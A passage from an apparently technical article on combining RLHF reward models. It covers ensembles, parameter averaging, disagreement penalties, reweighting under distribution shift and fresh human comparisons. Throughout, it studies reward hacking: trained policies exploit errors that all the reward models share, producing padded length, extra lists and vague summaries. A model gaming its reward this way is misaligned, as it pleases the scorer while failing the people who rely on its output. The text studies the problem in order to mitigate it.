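*Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, reached a less optimistic conclusion with real preference data. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare averages of models that shared their pretraining with averages of models that did not.

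The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Similar held-out scores therefore did not guarantee similar policies.

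The table shows how often a best-of-n summary beat one from the starting policy. The largest reward models ranked the n candidates, and a still larger one judged the comparison.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may have shared some of their errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

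They also found errors that all five models shared despite their different pretraining. When they trained a chatbot policy against the mean, the share of answers with lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because a vague summary has less in it that could be wrong.

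### Errors that no weighting removes

Write candidate m's reward for a response as

rₘ = r* + b + eₘ,

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all the candidates share, and eₘ is the candidate's own error. If the weights sum to one, the average is

r* + b + w₁e₁ + … + w_M e_M.

The weights can reduce the candidates' own errors but do not change b. Suppose b and each eₘ vary independently across responses, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single candidate's total error then has a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging five candidates equally reduces it to 0.55, and adding more candidates of this kind could not bring it below 0.5. The policy will still favour responses for which b is large.

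Splitting the data cleanly does not solve this problem, because all the candidates still learn from the same judges and the same range of responses. If the preferred responses in the data are slightly longer, every candidate may learn to reward length, even in responses far longer than any in the data.

Reward models trained on separate preference data may still share errors. *Helping or Herding?* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure the result. Both rewards rose, but the gap between them grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two reward models were built from language models with the same pretraining data, so the second may have shared some of the first one's errors. If so, the gap would understate the reward hacking.

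The remedy within averaging is to add a candidate that lacks the shared error. But cross-validation may give that candidate little weight if the error rarely affects the held-out pairs.

### Averaging parameters instead of rewards

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into one network. The models must have the same architecture and pretraining, because averaging the parameters of unrelated networks does not generally produce a working one. They can be fine-tuned with different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints. Training the policy then requires only one reward model, however many were averaged.

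Averaging the reward models' parameters generally gives different rewards from the weighted averages discussed so far, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. For the same reason, the log loss need not be convex in the averaging weights, and the optimality theorems for averaged predictions do not apply. The method also cannot combine models with different pretraining, which made the best ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*.

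Ramé and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified two-layer model. If a training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the rewards of many runs gives the feature a weight of p, whereas averaging the parameters gives it p². A feature that only 20% of runs learn therefore gets a weight of 0.2 under reward averaging and 0.04 under parameter averaging. Parameter averaging thus suppresses quirks of individual runs, including memorised labels. In an experiment with 25% of the training labels flipped, the parameter average reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the reward average did, and it was more accurate on responses from new policies. But a feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps its full weight under both methods, so parameter averaging would not remove an error that all the runs share.

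In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with the method beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. The same language model labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, so the result does not show whether the policy exploited that model's biases. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but did not improve the best policy. Ramé and colleagues tested reward averaging with only two models because it is computationally demanding, and it did worse than parameter averaging with two.

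Merging the models also hides their disagreement, which could have served as a warning. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) describe this as giving up information about uncertainty in exchange for robustness.

### Penalising disagreement

Hahami and colleagues show that the three combinations in the 2023 experiment with five seeds are all versions of one formula. It treats the candidates' rewards for a response as possible values of the true reward. An imaginary adversary can make the low values more probable, but pays a cost for doing so. The policy then receives

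−β log(mean of e^(−rₘ/β)),

where β sets the cost. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest reward. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose four candidates give a response a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −2, for a mean of 1.2.

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance / 2β |
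|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −14.80 |

With β = 0.1, the variance penalty produces a reward far below that of any candidate. Hahami and colleagues point out this risk but still recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because they contain too little information to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five candidates, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

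A penalty for disagreement protects against errors that only some candidates make, but not against errors they all share. In the notation above, the shared error b adds the same amount to every candidate's reward, so it doesn't change their variance. *Helping or Herding?* suggests that this is why its ensembles missed the changes in length and format. Far from the training data, all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

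Candidates can also appear to disagree because their rewards for a prompt include different arbitrary constants. *Helping or Herding?* reduced this problem with a small training penalty that pulled the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Reweighting the held-out pairs

A developer can make the existing held-out pairs more relevant by counting those that resemble the policy's responses more heavily. If the data came from the starting policy π₀ and the current policy is π, the loss on a pair of responses a and b gets the weight

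[π(a) / π₀(a)] × [π(b) / π₀(b)].

The judge's probability of choosing a or b does not appear, because it depends only on the responses, not on which policy wrote them. The weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy and remains convex in the model weights.

Reweighting the pairs helps if the candidates make different mistakes on responses that have become more common. In Gans's example with λ = 0.01, a pair containing A and C counts 18 times as much as before, so a candidate that ranks A above C could get a much larger weight in the average. If every candidate ranks C above A, reweighting cannot help.

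The reweighted estimate is also noisier. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 10,000 pairs in this example would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 660 unweighted pairs. Reweighting can't work at all if the data contain no pairs like the policy's.

The 2026 theorem in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* shows what is needed to guarantee near-optimal weights in this situation. Covariate shift means the inputs change but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. For preferences, this means the same kinds of judges apply the same standards to different responses. The method requires a sample of the new inputs, but it needs outcomes only for the original ones.

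Each candidate in the theorem is the same linear regression fitted with a different amount of reweighting. Raising the ratio of new to old input frequencies to the power 0 gives ordinary least squares, and the power 1 gives the full correction. The power 0.5 would reduce a weight of 100 to 10, which lowers the variance but leaves some bias. The method averages over these powers, and its squared error on the new inputs, after subtracting noise, approaches that of the best average. The main conditions are:

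- No input is more than a fixed number of times as common as before, which rules out inputs that never occurred in the old data.
- The error in estimating the frequency ratios is small compared with the unavoidable excess error of the best average.
- M² / (nξ²) approaches zero, where M is the number of candidates, ξ is that unavoidable excess error and n is the smaller of the two sample sizes.

With 11 candidates, 10,000 observations in each sample and an excess error of 0.02, the quantity in the last condition is about 30. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 3 million observations. The theorem also assumes weights chosen by a penalised criterion instead of cross-validation, and it does not cover log loss or neural networks. It therefore supports the general idea of averaging under a known shift, but it is not a guarantee for reweighted reward models.

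### Retraining the reward models on reweighted data

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the same pair weights to retrain the reward model on the original labels. This can repair an error that all the candidates share. A misspecified model can't fit every kind of pair well at once, and reweighting makes it fit the current policy's pairs better at the expense of others.

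The correction assumes that the starting policy could have produced every response the current policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models formally satisfy this assumption, since they give every response a nonzero probability. But a response with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to appear in a dataset of 10,000 pairs. Their error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, one term of the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the largest weight is above about 37. The method also requires the starting policy's probability for each response, which rules out many public datasets that mix responses from several models.

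In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Ackermann and colleagues trained the policy in stages and retrained the reward model before each new stage. They also changed the penalty to measure the policy's distance from its latest version instead of the original. They used a larger reward model to judge the results.

| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
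| Standard training with the new distance penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new distance penalty alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Each figure comes from a single training run. The reweighting was also extremely weak because, to limit variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01. The comparison includes no run with a reward model retrained on unweighted data, so it is unclear how much the reweighting contributed.

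### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct solution is to have people compare responses from the current policy. Unlike the other approaches, this does not require the old data to cover the new responses. In Gans's example with λ = 0.01, a thousand new judgements of pairs drawn from the trained policy would include about 356 comparisons of A with C, up from 20 before training.

If at least one candidate ranks the new responses well, the developer can freeze the candidates and use the fresh pairs only to refit the weights. With five candidates and 1,000 independent pairs, estimating the weights adds only about 0.002 to the expected log loss. If all the candidates make the same error, the developer has to train them on some of the fresh pairs and reserve others for weighting.

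Fresh comparisons help only if judges can recognise what is wrong with the new responses. If people prefer longer answers even when these are no better, collecting more of their judgements will reinforce the error. Collecting judgements is also slow and expensive, and one round may not be enough because training against the updated average changes the policy again.

Even a small fresh sample can show when the old held-out score is no longer informative. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a fall from 92.5% to 80%, as at λ = 0.1 in the example, would be easy to detect. It would also appear well before the share of acceptable responses began to decline.
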